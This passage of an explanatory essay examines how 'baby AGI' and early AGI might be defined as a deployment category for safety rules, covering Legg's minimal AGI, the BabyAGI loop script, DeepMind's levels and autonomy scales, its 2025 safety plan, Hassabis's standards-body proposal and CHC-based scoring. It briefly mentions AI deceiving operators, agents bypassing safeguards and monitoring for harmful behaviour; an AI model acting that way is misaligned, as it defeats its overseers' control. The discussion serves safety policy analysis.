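# "Baby AGI" and early artificial general intelligence as a deployment category: definitions and thresholds for safety

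## What "baby AGI" and early AGI refer to, and what a deployment category needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about which people and tasks should count and how well a system must perform. Early AGI is a system that only just meets or falls just short of a stated definition of AGI. "Baby AGI" is an informal name for roughly the same thing, though people use it in several incompatible senses. Interest in the idea comes largely from concern about safety. If systems near the AGI threshold pose dangers that earlier ones did not, it may make sense to treat them as a class and require extra precautions before release. Existing terms do not yet define the boundary that such a class needs.

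The term "artificial general intelligence" is older than any agreed definition of it. Computer scientists took it up around the turn of the century because, as Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, they disliked the narrowing of their field to projects such as the chess computer Deep Blue. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested the term to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who was planning a book on machines with broad abilities. Neither knew that Mark Gubrud had already used it in a 1997 paper. In Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg recalls that he meant it as the name of a field of study. Then people online began asking when AGI would arrive, and the term came to mean a kind of machine.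 That use needs a definition, and Legg concedes that not giving one was perhaps a mistake.

### Four choices inside any definition

The most obvious choice in defining AGI is the comparison group, since an average adult, a skilled worker and the best living expert set very different bars. Legg's lowest bar is what people can typically do, and he calls a system that reaches it minimal AGI. He reasons that a lower bar would include systems that fail where an ordinary person succeeds, while a much higher one would exclude many people, who presumably have general intelligence. His full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including developing new physical theories and composing great symphonies. He gives minimal AGI a 50 percent chance by 2028, and The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he expects full AGI three to six years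 after minimal AGI.

Even one person's threshold for AGI can change. On social media, Legg wrote of AI that is better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks people typically do, whereas in the interview he required only that it match typical human performance. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry's forecasts, objected in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent* that the social media wording was itself a large retreat from what he and Legg had discussed in public a year earlier.

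Definitions of AGI also differ in the range of tasks they require. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, asks for an AI as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual work that can be done on a computer. He notes that this leaves out the physical world, dealings with other people, and most actual jobs, since computer work is only one part of them. Others have proposed testing whether a robot can cook in a kitchen it has never seen, or whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million. Legg objects that a trading algorithm might pass the money test and be able to do nothing else.

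Definitions also differ in how reliable a system must be, which is easier to overlook. Mollick's definition uses the word "most" twice, so a system can fail many tasks and still qualify. Legg's procedure is much stricter. He would test the system on a large set of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which typical human performance is known, and a single failure would disqualify it. If it passed, a team would have a month or two, with permission to look inside the system, to find a cognitive task that people can typically do and it cannot. Finding one would also disqualify the system. If the team found none, Legg would consider the system an AGI for practical purposes.

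The last choice is how much the system must do without help. In November 2026 Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2, then Anthropic's newest model, to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take at most 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service telling equipment sales representatives which park and water projects local governments were planning. It then read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues. The plan would have impressed Mollick if it had come from a team of MBA students. He stopped the experiment before the business opened, partly because he doubted that the model could keep it running, and concluded that if AGI means consistently running a business alone, it has probably not arrived. The model therefore fell short of AGI on autonomy in the same week that it came close on expertise.

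People who announce AGI seldom say how they made these choices. In September 2026, the heads of two technology companies declared that AGI was here or nearly here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

### A program, a research stage and a level of ability

The best-known use of the "baby" name is BabyAGI, a Python script that Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, put online in the spring of 2023. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, traces the name to a friend of Nakajima's who saw the prototype on Twitter. Nakajima wrote that he did not mean to imply the program was AGI.

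BabyAGI is a program with 105 lines of working code that runs in a loop. The user supplies an objective and a first task. The script sends the top task on its list to OpenAI's language model, along with the objective and relevant earlier results, and stores the answer in a database that serves as memory. In a second prompt, it gives the model the objective, the latest result and the outstanding tasks, and asks for any new tasks that follow. In a third, it asks the model to put the whole list in order of priority. The script then repeats the process with the new top task and has no built-in end.

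Nakajima's first version produced text but did not carry out anything it proposed. Within weeks, other developers had built versions that acted on the internet. Kahn listed the worries at the time, which were that the endless loop could run up huge bills, that agents that write and run their own code could commit fraud and cyberattacks, and that agents could make purchases the user never intended. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told him that such agents were potentially much more powerful than the language models inside them, and that it was easy to imagine them becoming hard to control.

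BabyAGI was nowhere near AGI, but it is relevant to setting safety thresholds. All of its intelligence came from OpenAI's model. Without training anything, Nakajima added a harness, the software around a model that manages its memory and tools and carries out its actions. A test of the model alone would have given the same score before and after BabyAGI appeared. Anyone defining a safety category therefore has to specify whether it applies to a model or to a model together with its harness, and who is responsible for the harness when someone unconnected to the model's developer writes it.

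In the research tradition around Goertzel, the comparison with infancy is nearly literal. Bieger et al. (2014), in *Raising AI*, distinguish potential from realised intelligence. A human baby has the potential to think like an adult, but its realised intelligence is low, and it soon dies if left alone. Some would-be AGI systems, including Goertzel's OpenCog, are meant to start with equally low realised intelligence and learn good behaviour by interacting with a complex environment. Bugaj and Goertzel (2009), in *AGI Preschool*, designed such environments, modelled loosely on real preschools and partly set in virtual worlds, where researchers could teach and test early-stage systems. Researchers on Goertzel's earlier Novamente project described teaching "baby AIs" and charted their progress in stages borrowed from the child psychologist Jean Piaget.

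Goertzel now tends to write "proto-AGI". His example in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, published just after the AGI-26 conference in 2026, is OmegaClaw, which connects language models to a store of structured knowledge, giving them longer memory and letting them reason over what they know. He calls it "not yet an AGI". It is a prototype, and the plan is to add one mechanism at a time and run tests after each addition to decide whether to keep it.

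In this usage, a system counts as a baby AGI because of its design and its prospects. A low score does not disqualify it, because a baby AGI is expected to be weak. This makes the definition awkward for safety purposes, since it includes weak prototypes and excludes a very capable model that nobody intends to develop further. A regulator would also have to judge how much a prototype will improve. Goertzel gives a reason to think this is hard, which is that twenty mechanisms working together may perform far better than any nineteen of them would have suggested.

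In the remaining sense, baby AGI is a level of ability. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, defines it as a system whose ability to solve novel problems falls well within the human range, even if below the average. The post's next levels are weak AGI, which reasons at a human level but may lack long-term memory, perception or the ability to keep learning, and strong AGI, which can do everything the average person can do on a computer. It classes anything that equals or surpasses the very best humans as superintelligence. The lowest level on Google DeepMind's scale of AGI, "Emerging AGI", is comparable to baby AGI.

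If a legislature required extra safeguards for "baby AGI" without defining the term, the rule would cover a hobbyist's script, a laboratory prototype that can barely manage preschool tasks, or most chatbots on the market, depending on the reader. One safety proposal also uses the name for a numerical threshold. Mollick's "Jagged AGI" means a system that is superhuman in many areas but unreliable enough in others that people need expertise to know where it works. Willison (2025) quotes Mollick applying the phrase to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and in November 2026 Mollick applied it to Fable 5.2. The phrase describes these models' uneven abilities well enough, but it fits models nineteen months apart in a period of very fast progress, so regulators can't use it to decide when precautions should begin.

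### The dispute over ordinary ability

The LessWrong post argues that requiring AGI to do anything a human can do demands far more than normal human ability, though it sounds like the same thing. Because some humans are geniuses like Einstein, the AGI would need to be a genius in every field at once, which no person has ever been. The poster objects to this definition partly because it could mislead the public. If the first named milestone is far beyond ordinary people, the public will think AGI is distant even as systems overtake most of them. On the poster's scale, baby AGI already existed and was no more than two years old, and weak AGI was almost here.

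One commenter reversed the title, arguing that a definition of AGI is bad if it includes most humans. In the commenter's view, humanity is formidable mostly because a few people do things that most people cannot. An AI with below-average reasoning therefore has little to do with the dangers described in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which shaped the debate. Readers who have heard for years that AGI could kill everyone will assume, when told that AGI exists, that this dangerous kind of AI exists. The commenter concluded that current AI should not be called AGI because it is not the AI those readers have in mind.

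The poster replied that this example supported the other side. Bostrom's subject is superintelligence, as the title shows, and the scenario *AI 2027* also attributes human extinction to superintelligence. The poster asked who had credibly argued that mere AGI would cause human extinction.

Both of them assume that danger follows general ability, but they differ over which level of ability should get the frightening name. Goertzel disputes the assumption in an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, where he says that AI below human level could also kill everybody. His example is a coding assistant connected to the American military's systems, whose faulty code ends up controlling nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. He allows that this might kill a large part of humanity without ending it. The example is a weak forecast, since it depends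 on someone making a very foolish connection, but it is a sound objection to ranking risk by general ability alone, because the harm comes from what the system can access.

The commenter is right that calling a system AGI does not imply that it is dangerous, and the warnings in *Superintelligence* do not make a safety rule urgent for every system called AGI. Baby AGI could still be unsafe to release, depending on its particular abilities and on access, neither of which the LessWrong scale measures.

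Another commenter raised a difficulty for every such scale. People had expected that a machine with the broad abilities of GPT models could also do everything else humans do on a computer, and they were wrong. The commenter proposed comparing the AI with a median person who has had a month's training in each task, because most people don't know the rules of chess, yet one would expect an AGI to play a passable game. The poster agreed, provided that the AI gets the same training as the human. That is sensible, but it makes the test much more expensive, and the result depends on how well someone trains the system before scoring it.

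### Test, decider and consequences

Vague concepts are often good enough for research. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, gives "number" and "self-driving car" as examples of ideas that people worked with fruitfully before anyone had defined them precisely. A rule about releases needs a more precise definition, because someone has to decide on a particular day whether a particular system can be released, often when a company has a great deal of money at stake.

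A deployment category is a class of systems with a test for membership, someone who applies the test, and conditions on release that depend on the result. European driving licences have a similar structure. A vehicle above 3.5 tonnes generally requires a further licence. The test is weight, which is a crude proxy for danger but which anyone can check. A public authority enforces the limit, and the driver must pass another examination.

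Legg's minimal AGI has an unusually well-specified test. He proposes a team of testers but does not say who would appoint it, and he attaches no consequences to the result. He thinks of the milestone as a historical moment, when machines come to belong in a similar category to human intelligence, and adds that reaching it need not revolutionise the world. The LessWrong scale has rough descriptions instead of a test, and no decider or consequences. Neither was built to govern a release, so anyone who wants to use them that way has to add the missing parts.

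A threshold can let through a system that needed safeguards, or impose safeguards on one that did not. The second error costs money and delays useful products, and if it happens often, people stop taking the category seriously. If missing a dangerous system would be a hundred times as harmful as restricting a harmless one, it makes sense to restrict any system with more than about a one in a hundred chance of being dangerous. These numbers are invented, and real estimates would be contentious, but they illustrate why a safety threshold may sit well below the point at which most researchers would agree to call a system "AGI".

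Jaggedness, the very uneven ability of current systems, makes this worse because a single failure keeps a system out of the class under Legg's test. In a 2025 Google DeepMind interview, he mentioned that models still had trouble counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram. A model with that weakness and an expert's command of chemistry would not be minimal AGI, so a rule that applied only from minimal AGI onwards would not cover it. The strictness is reasonable in a definition of generality, but when used as a safety trigger it errs towards letting dangerous systems through. Legg seems aware of the problem, since he argues in the same interview that society needs to know the whole distribution of a system's strengths and weaknesses, not just a single dimension.

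### Release and internal deployment

Deployment begins well before a model's public release. The developer first uses the model inside the company, which is called internal deployment, and may then give selected outsiders early access (Mollick had Fable 5.2 before the public did) before opening it to everyone. Internal deployment also includes the use of models that are never released.

Public release and internal use carry different enough risks that one threshold may not suit both. Public release exposes a model to very many strangers, some of them malicious, so the natural precautions are misuse filters, access limits and monitoring. Users inside the company are few and mostly trusted, but the model may be writing the company's own code, handling its security or helping to build the next model. A mistake in that work, or a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend, can do damage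 that no filter on customers' requests would catch.

Goertzel's plans for OmegaClaw show how early this can begin. At AGI-26 he met many researchers who were telling their agents to download large numbers of papers and turn them into an AGI. In his own, more careful version, groups of agents would build the test environments, write the specialist programs that calibrate them, add new mechanisms to their own architecture and measure the result. A new component would first run in "shadow mode" beside the one it might replace, and would gain authority only after it had proved itself. In one of the test environments, a simple fixed program would decide what is permitted, so that the learning components could not gain new permissions through persuasion. People would occasionally choose directions and reject changes that troubled them. Goertzel admits that the plan may stall and that its central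 hypothesis has not been demonstrated.

He says these systems fall short of AGI but are meant to help build it. A category that began at AGI would exclude them, and one that took effect only at public release would come after they had already done the work that makes them a concern. A threshold for internal deployment would have to depend on what the system is permitted to do inside the company, and someone would have to check it before the work starts. At that stage, usually only the developers are in a position to check.

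## Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

Researchers at Google DeepMind presented a scale of AGI levels in 2023, and its "Emerging AGI" level most resembles "baby AGI". Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compare nine earlier definitions of AGI, starting with the Turing test, and conclude that a series of levels would be more useful than a single endpoint. They had in mind the levels of driving automation, which made it easier to discuss progress and policy on self-driving cars, and hoped regulators could use the levels of AGI in a similar way.

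The scale rates systems on performance, which is how well they do a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which they perform that well. A narrow system does one clearly defined task or set of tasks. A general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
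|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
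| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

AlphaFold shows why the scale needs both dimensions. It predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins better than the world's top scientists, but it is not any kind of AGI because it does only that one task.

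The percentiles refer to adults who already have the skill. Testers would compare a system's written English, for instance, only with that of people who are literate and fluent in the language. Dangerous skills tend to be rare, so a system can outperform nearly everyone alive at one and still be rated only Competent. This would be true of a system at the 50th percentile in virology, which is as good as the median virologist. The level below is defined by comparison with unskilled people. In virology it covers a wide range of ability, from that of a beginner to just below that of the median virologist, and a system in the upper part of that range might give a malicious beginner dangerous help.

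In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots, ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2, as Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple code, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and getting facts right. A system's overall level is the one it reaches on most tasks, so the chatbots were Emerging AGI. No public system had reached Competent AGI, the level the team thought closest to many existing definitions of AGI, including Legg's. A revised version of the paper from September 2025 repeats these ratings, but they are not evidence about the level of any current model because they describe products from a time when chatbots were weak at mathematics.

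The ratings are based on what a system can do, whether or not anyone has released it. This suits a safety rule, because a developer can in principle determine a system's level before releasing it or using it internally. In everyday use, a system may perform below its rated level. The team rated DALL-E 2 as Expert because it drew better than most people, but suspected that it was only Competent in practice, since most users could not write the prompts that produced its best work. A safety test should use the higher rating, because people who want to do harm may learn how to get a system to perform at its best.

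### How many tasks are "most"?

A model's level depends on the share of tasks it must perform at a given standard to earn the corresponding level. For example, a model might perform at the 99th percentile on 60 percent of tasks and below the median on the rest, though never worse than an unskilled person. It would meet the Exceptional, Expert and Competent standards on the same 60 percent of tasks, and the Emerging standard on all of them. It would therefore be an Exceptional AGI if the required share were 60 percent or less, and an Emerging AGI, the same level as the ChatGPT of 2023, if the share were any higher, but it could not be a Competent or Expert AGI at any required share.

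The paper contains support for both answers. Morris and colleagues write that if a system passes the majority of a benchmark at some level, testers can assume for practical purposes that it has that level. They expect the required share to be very high, though probably short of 100 percent, but they decline to give a number and call the matter an open research question. They also write that testers can show a system is not an AGI at a given level simply by finding tasks that people can typically do and it cannot. That sounds close to the single-failure test that Legg, one of the paper's authors, described later.

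The choice of tasks can change the level just as easily. Suppose that *q* is anything over half and that a model passes 60 of a benchmark's 100 tasks. If the testers add 20 tasks that the model does badly, it passes only 60 of 120 and drops from Exceptional to Emerging, although the model itself has not changed. If *q* is 90 percent instead, removing 34 of the 40 tasks it does badly would raise it from Emerging to Exceptional, since it would then pass 60 of 66. This can happen without cheating, because honest testers could disagree about whether spatial reasoning is one task or twenty.

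Morris and colleagues do not propose a benchmark, because they think developing one is very complex and needs people from many organisations and disciplines. They envision a "living" benchmark, to which testers would keep adding tasks. It would include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but they leave open whether a system must pass any particular task. This approach makes sense for research but would be awkward in a regulation. Testers learn most from tasks that current systems fail, and adding those tasks would lower the systems' levels, so a developer's legal obligations could lapse because the benchmark had become harder.

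### The separate scale of autonomy

The team considers capability only part of what makes a system risky, so they add a second scale for how people use it. At Level 0, people work without AI. At Level 1, the AI is a tool, such as a grammar checker, and a person fully controls the task. At Level 2, it is a consultant that does substantial work, such as summarising a set of documents, but only when asked. At Level 3, it is a collaborator that works with a person on equal terms, and the two coordinate goals and tasks as they go. At Level 4, it is an expert that leads the work while people give guidance or do parts of it. At Level 5, it is a fully autonomous agent.

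The risks change with the level of autonomy. Morris and colleagues list over-trust and targeted manipulation for AI used as a consultant, mass displacement of workers for AI used as an expert, and misalignment and concentration of power for AI used as an agent. Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy feasible, but designers and users may have good reasons to choose a lower level. For example, candidates for a driving licence will still have to drive in the exam even when cars can drive themselves everywhere.

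One model can therefore need different precautions in different uses. A law firm could have a model summarise contracts when a lawyer asks, or let the same model negotiate and sign contracts overnight. For the summaries, spot checks and some training for lawyers who trust the model too much may be enough. A model that signs contracts needs limits on what it may agree to, a log of its actions and someone who can stop it. The model's benchmark scores are the same in both cases, so a rule based only on them would be too strict for the summaries or too lax for the signing.

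The autonomy scale is a weaker guide to when these precautions become necessary. Morris and colleagues expected fully autonomous agents to become likely only with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. They meant agents that work well, and their definition of Level 5 assumes a system that acts as intended without continuous oversight and knows when to consult a person. But people give models autonomy before the models are ready for it. BabyAGI had already put an Emerging model into an endless loop in the spring of 2023. By May 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis was calling AI agents a "practice run" for AGI in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), so in his view agents have come first. A safety rule has to cover autonomy granted too early, which is probably the most dangerous kind.

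### "Emerging" as a safety trigger

Morris and colleagues connect levels of AGI with kinds of risk. Below Expert AGI, they expect harm to come mostly from what people do with a system, whether by accident or from malice. Expert AGI would probably displace many workers, though it would make fewer mistakes than systems at lower levels. Extreme risks, such as an AI deceiving its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal, are most likely to emerge with Exceptional AGI and superintelligence.

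If *Levels of AGI* is right about this, precautions against misuse should begin at Emerging AGI, where misuse is already a risk. But that level includes systems too different for one set of safeguards. Every major chatbot of 2023 belongs to it and, if *q* is 90 percent, so does the model that outperforms 99 percent of skilled adults on 60 percent of tasks. Safeguards strict enough for that model would be a waste of effort on Llama 2, and safeguards suited to Llama 2 would do little to contain the stronger model. "Emerging" could at most trigger a light requirement, such as a duty to test for dangerous abilities, and a legislature could get the same result by applying the duty to all general-purpose chatbots.

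Starting at Competent AGI instead would shrink the class, but membership would still depend on performance on most tasks, and a dangerous ability may involve only a few. Morris and colleagues warn that the order in which a system acquires skills may affect safety, and that it could be dangerous for a system to become strong in chemical engineering before it is strong in ethical reasoning. They recommend that a model's documentation list its levels on different tasks, which would be far more useful to a regulator than the overall level. They also lean towards testing for deception, persuasion and advanced biochemistry in a secure environment, although they worry that malicious developers could use a public test to improve their models in those areas.

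The scale is incomplete as a deployment category. Morris and colleagues only partly specify its test, do not say who should apply it, and attach no release conditions to any level.

### The 2025 safety plan

Google DeepMind safety researchers later used the scale in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which plans for Exceptional AGI. This is the 99th-percentile level, three levels above the chatbots of 2023. It is well above the definition in the company's announcement of the paper, which described AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks (Google, 2025).

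Safeguards may still be needed before Level 4. Shah and colleagues write that different severe harms depend on different capabilities, so nobody can pinpoint one level at which the risks will appear. They use Level 4 as an illustration and to limit the scope of their research, which covers agents and some aspects of AI improving itself but leaves the risks specific to superintelligence for later.

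They plan so far ahead because some harms are too large to wait for and correct afterwards. For most risks of a new technology, they favour releasing it in stages, watching what goes wrong and then tightening the rules, because premature regulation can sacrifice benefits without preventing much harm. That approach fails for what they call severe harm, an incident consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. Developers then have to act early, on limited evidence, and may choose measures that turn out to be unnecessary or impractical.

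Shah and colleagues partly escape this dilemma by assuming that progress is approximately continuous. They expect no large jumps in general capabilities as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. A developer can then prepare for the next few increases in scale, test its safeguards on existing models and postpone more distant problems. Progress could still be fast, because the assumption relates capabilities to inputs rather than to time. The team thinks it plausible that AI will automate research and so speed up its own development, and that powerful AI will exist by 2030. They therefore prefer safeguards that developers can add quickly to current training methods.

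The plan bases those safeguards on whether a model could cause severe harm rather than on its level, so a model could need them without being an AGI by any definition. For misuse, a developer works out how an attacker could cause severe harm, tests the model for the abilities the attacker would need, and decides in advance what score would show that the harm is possible. A model that reaches the score gets filters, monitoring, restricted access and better protection for its weights, and testers then try to defeat these safeguards. Google DeepMind applies this method through its Frontier Safety Framework. For misalignment, a developer can at first argue that the model could not cause severe harm even if it tried. Shah and colleagues accepted that argument for the models of early 2025 but warned that it might soon stop working. A developer might then have to show, for instance, that its monitoring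 would catch harmful behaviour in time.

Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, told Fortune (2025) that the plan was an "admirable effort" but that much more was needed. Shah and colleagues concede much of this. They describe their technical work as half of the picture and governance as at least equally important, because an attacker blocked by one developer's safeguards can switch to a less secure model from another. Legg also argued in Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) that the technology "can and should be regulated". Under the plan, the company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them.

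### Profiles in place of levels

In March 2026 Google DeepMind returned to the problem of the missing benchmark. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Morris and Legg, divides cognition into ten faculties drawn from psychology, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes giving people and AI systems the same tests and plotting each system's percentile on every faculty. The result is a profile with no overall level, so nobody has to choose a value of *q* to describe a model that is very good at some things and poor at others.

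Burnell and colleagues also propose a different comparison group, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The 2023 scale uses adults who have the relevant skill, so the two kinds of percentile are not interchangeable. Far fewer than one adult in a hundred is a chemist, so a system could reach the 99th percentile of the new sample in chemistry and still be worse than the median chemist.

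Two parts of the proposal would help a regulator. Burnell and colleagues want test questions kept private and an independent auditor to check both the tasks and the results. They would also test the whole system, including any built-in tools, which addresses part of the problem that BabyAGI raised. They acknowledge the drawback that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Many of the tests do not exist yet. The team found large gaps in those for learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking), and Google DeepMind launched a public competition to help fill them.

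A profile would still be a poor safety trigger by itself. "Problem solving" is a single faculty that covers every specialist field, so averaging across biochemistry, law and accounting could hide an alarming score in biochemistry. Burnell and colleagues do not offer the profile as a release test. They consider it critical to test a system separately in the work it will do, and they want other tests for tendencies such as willingness to take risks.

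The company's definition of AGI has become more demanding. In September 2026, Google DeepMind opened the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that the institute's launch essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain and describes today's systems as still failing at some basic tasks. The 2025 announcement had required human ability at only "most" cognitive tasks. If a law had used the company's definition as its trigger, the change from "most" to "all" would have exempted any system that lacked even one of these capabilities. The institute does not speak officially for Google, but Hassabis had used the same definition that summer.

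### Hassabis's plan for a standards body

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), by Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed a release rule that does not depend on AGI. He wrote that AGI was probably only a few years away and that safety measures could not wait for it. The United States would create a standards body, funded mostly by industry and overseen by the federal government, much like the organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The body would choose benchmarks, and a model that met the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class".

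Developers would at first submit such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test them for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields, and could test agents for deception and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Once the procedure was shown to work, models would have to pass it before release in the American market, including foreign and open models. Models below the frontier would be exempt.

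This is a full deployment category because it has a test, an independent decision-maker and consequences. It also separates two questions that the levels of AGI combine. It uses general benchmarks to select the models that need examining, and tests of particular dangers to determine whether those models are safe to release.

The weakness is that the frontier keeps advancing. Hassabis wants the body to update its benchmarks regularly to keep pace with AI, perhaps every quarter at first. If the thresholds rise as well, a start-up could release a model next year without review, even though an equally capable model needed one this year. That may be acceptable if defences have improved by then, or if equally capable models are already available to everyone. It would be a mistake if this year's model had passed only because of safeguards that the start-up's model lacks. A fixed capability threshold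 would avoid this problem, but it would cover more and more models as the technology spreads.

Other critics thought the proposal too weak. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz collected several responses in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. Aaron Scher called the policy far too little, too late, and Nate Soares of MIRI objected that Hassabis proposed a body to test whether models are dangerous but had no plan for what to do if they are. Soares's objection is a little too strong. A model that failed the compulsory version could not be sold in the United States, and Hassabis would let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if necessary. However, he states no consequence for a bad result during the voluntary phase. Even the compulsory version restricts only release, so a developer could still use a failed model to build the next one, although Hassabis names AI systems that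 improve themselves as a coming danger.

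## Scoring AGI with tests of human cognition

Morris and colleagues left open which tasks a test of AGI should include. In October 2025, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposed a long list of tasks adapted from the tests psychologists give to people. The 33 researchers who wrote it include Gary Marcus, a critic of AGI forecasts, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist whose research helped shape the theory behind the list. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. This means one highly proficient person, with or without a degree, not the combined knowledge of all educated people.

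The tasks follow Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which arranges human mental abilities in a hierarchy. Psychologists developed it over more than a century by giving people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering pairs of unrelated items. The middle level contains broad abilities, such as reasoning and visual processing. The top level is a general factor, *g*, which reflects that people strong in one broad ability tend to be strong in the others. Most major intelligence tests now follow this theory.

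Hendrycks and colleagues score AI systems on ten broad abilities, leaving out physical ones such as touch and movement. To reward breadth, they make each ability worth 10 points, and they count a system with all 100 points as an AGI.

| Area | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
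| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems ranging from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what someone said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
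| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, explain where GPT-5 lost points. (Khoja is one of the 33.) GPT-5 invented answers to more than 30 percent of the questions on a test of obscure facts and scored 59.7 percent on a test of spatial memory, below the human average. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to fix nearly all of these weaknesses. The exception is long-term storage. A model's weights stop changing when training ends, so it learns nothing lasting from the people who use it. They think changing this will take a breakthrough. Khoja gave a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028,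 and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

The 2025 figures are still used but badly out of date. In August 2026 the Hendrycks and colleagues project page listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still took its scores for a frontier model from the 2025 results. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, about 2.5 points above the leading model of that June, and Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026. Long-term storage may have improved less than the other abilities. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* judged that even OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra teaches itself things only within a single session.

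Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and let graders choose the best tests available, so anyone can produce new scores. This makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training on the test questions. Graders can also disagree in good faith, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect. The disagreements could be large, since Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models score 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they get the puzzles as text instead of pictures. Burnell and colleagues also object that existing attempts to measure progress towards AGI, including this one, lack robust comparisons with how people perform on the same tasks.

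### Two models with a total of 90

Suppose that Model A earns 9 points in each of ten areas, while Model B earns 10 in nine areas and 0 in long-term storage. Both total 90. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system like Model B would have a form of "amnesia", so the total could be misleading, and they say testers should report the whole profile.

Which model is more dangerous depends on the kind of harm. Someone using a model to plan an attack can keep notes and paste them into each new session, so Model B's inability to remember earlier sessions is only a nuisance. Its slightly better reasoning may make it more useful to the attacker than Model A. If the concern is that a model will pursue its own aims for weeks, Model A is the greater worry, because it could remember what it had tried and which of its actions people had noticed. It could also change as it learned, so the developer's pre-release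 test results would gradually stop applying to the model in use. Adding up the area scores hides where each model lost points, which is the information needed to tell these cases apart.

Outsiders can also partly compensate for the amnesia. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds that use a strength to cover for a weakness, such as feeding a model a huge amount of text at once because it cannot remember earlier sessions. They consider this expensive and unworkable for tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. A harness that saves notes can go further, and the standard setup in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With a good enough harness, Model B could do much of what makes Model A worrying and still score zero for storage.

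One response is to change the arithmetic. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strength in one area make up for failure in another. He replaces it with the generalised mean of the area scores *s*, written as fractions of 1:

*M(p)* = (average of *s^p*)^(1/*p*)

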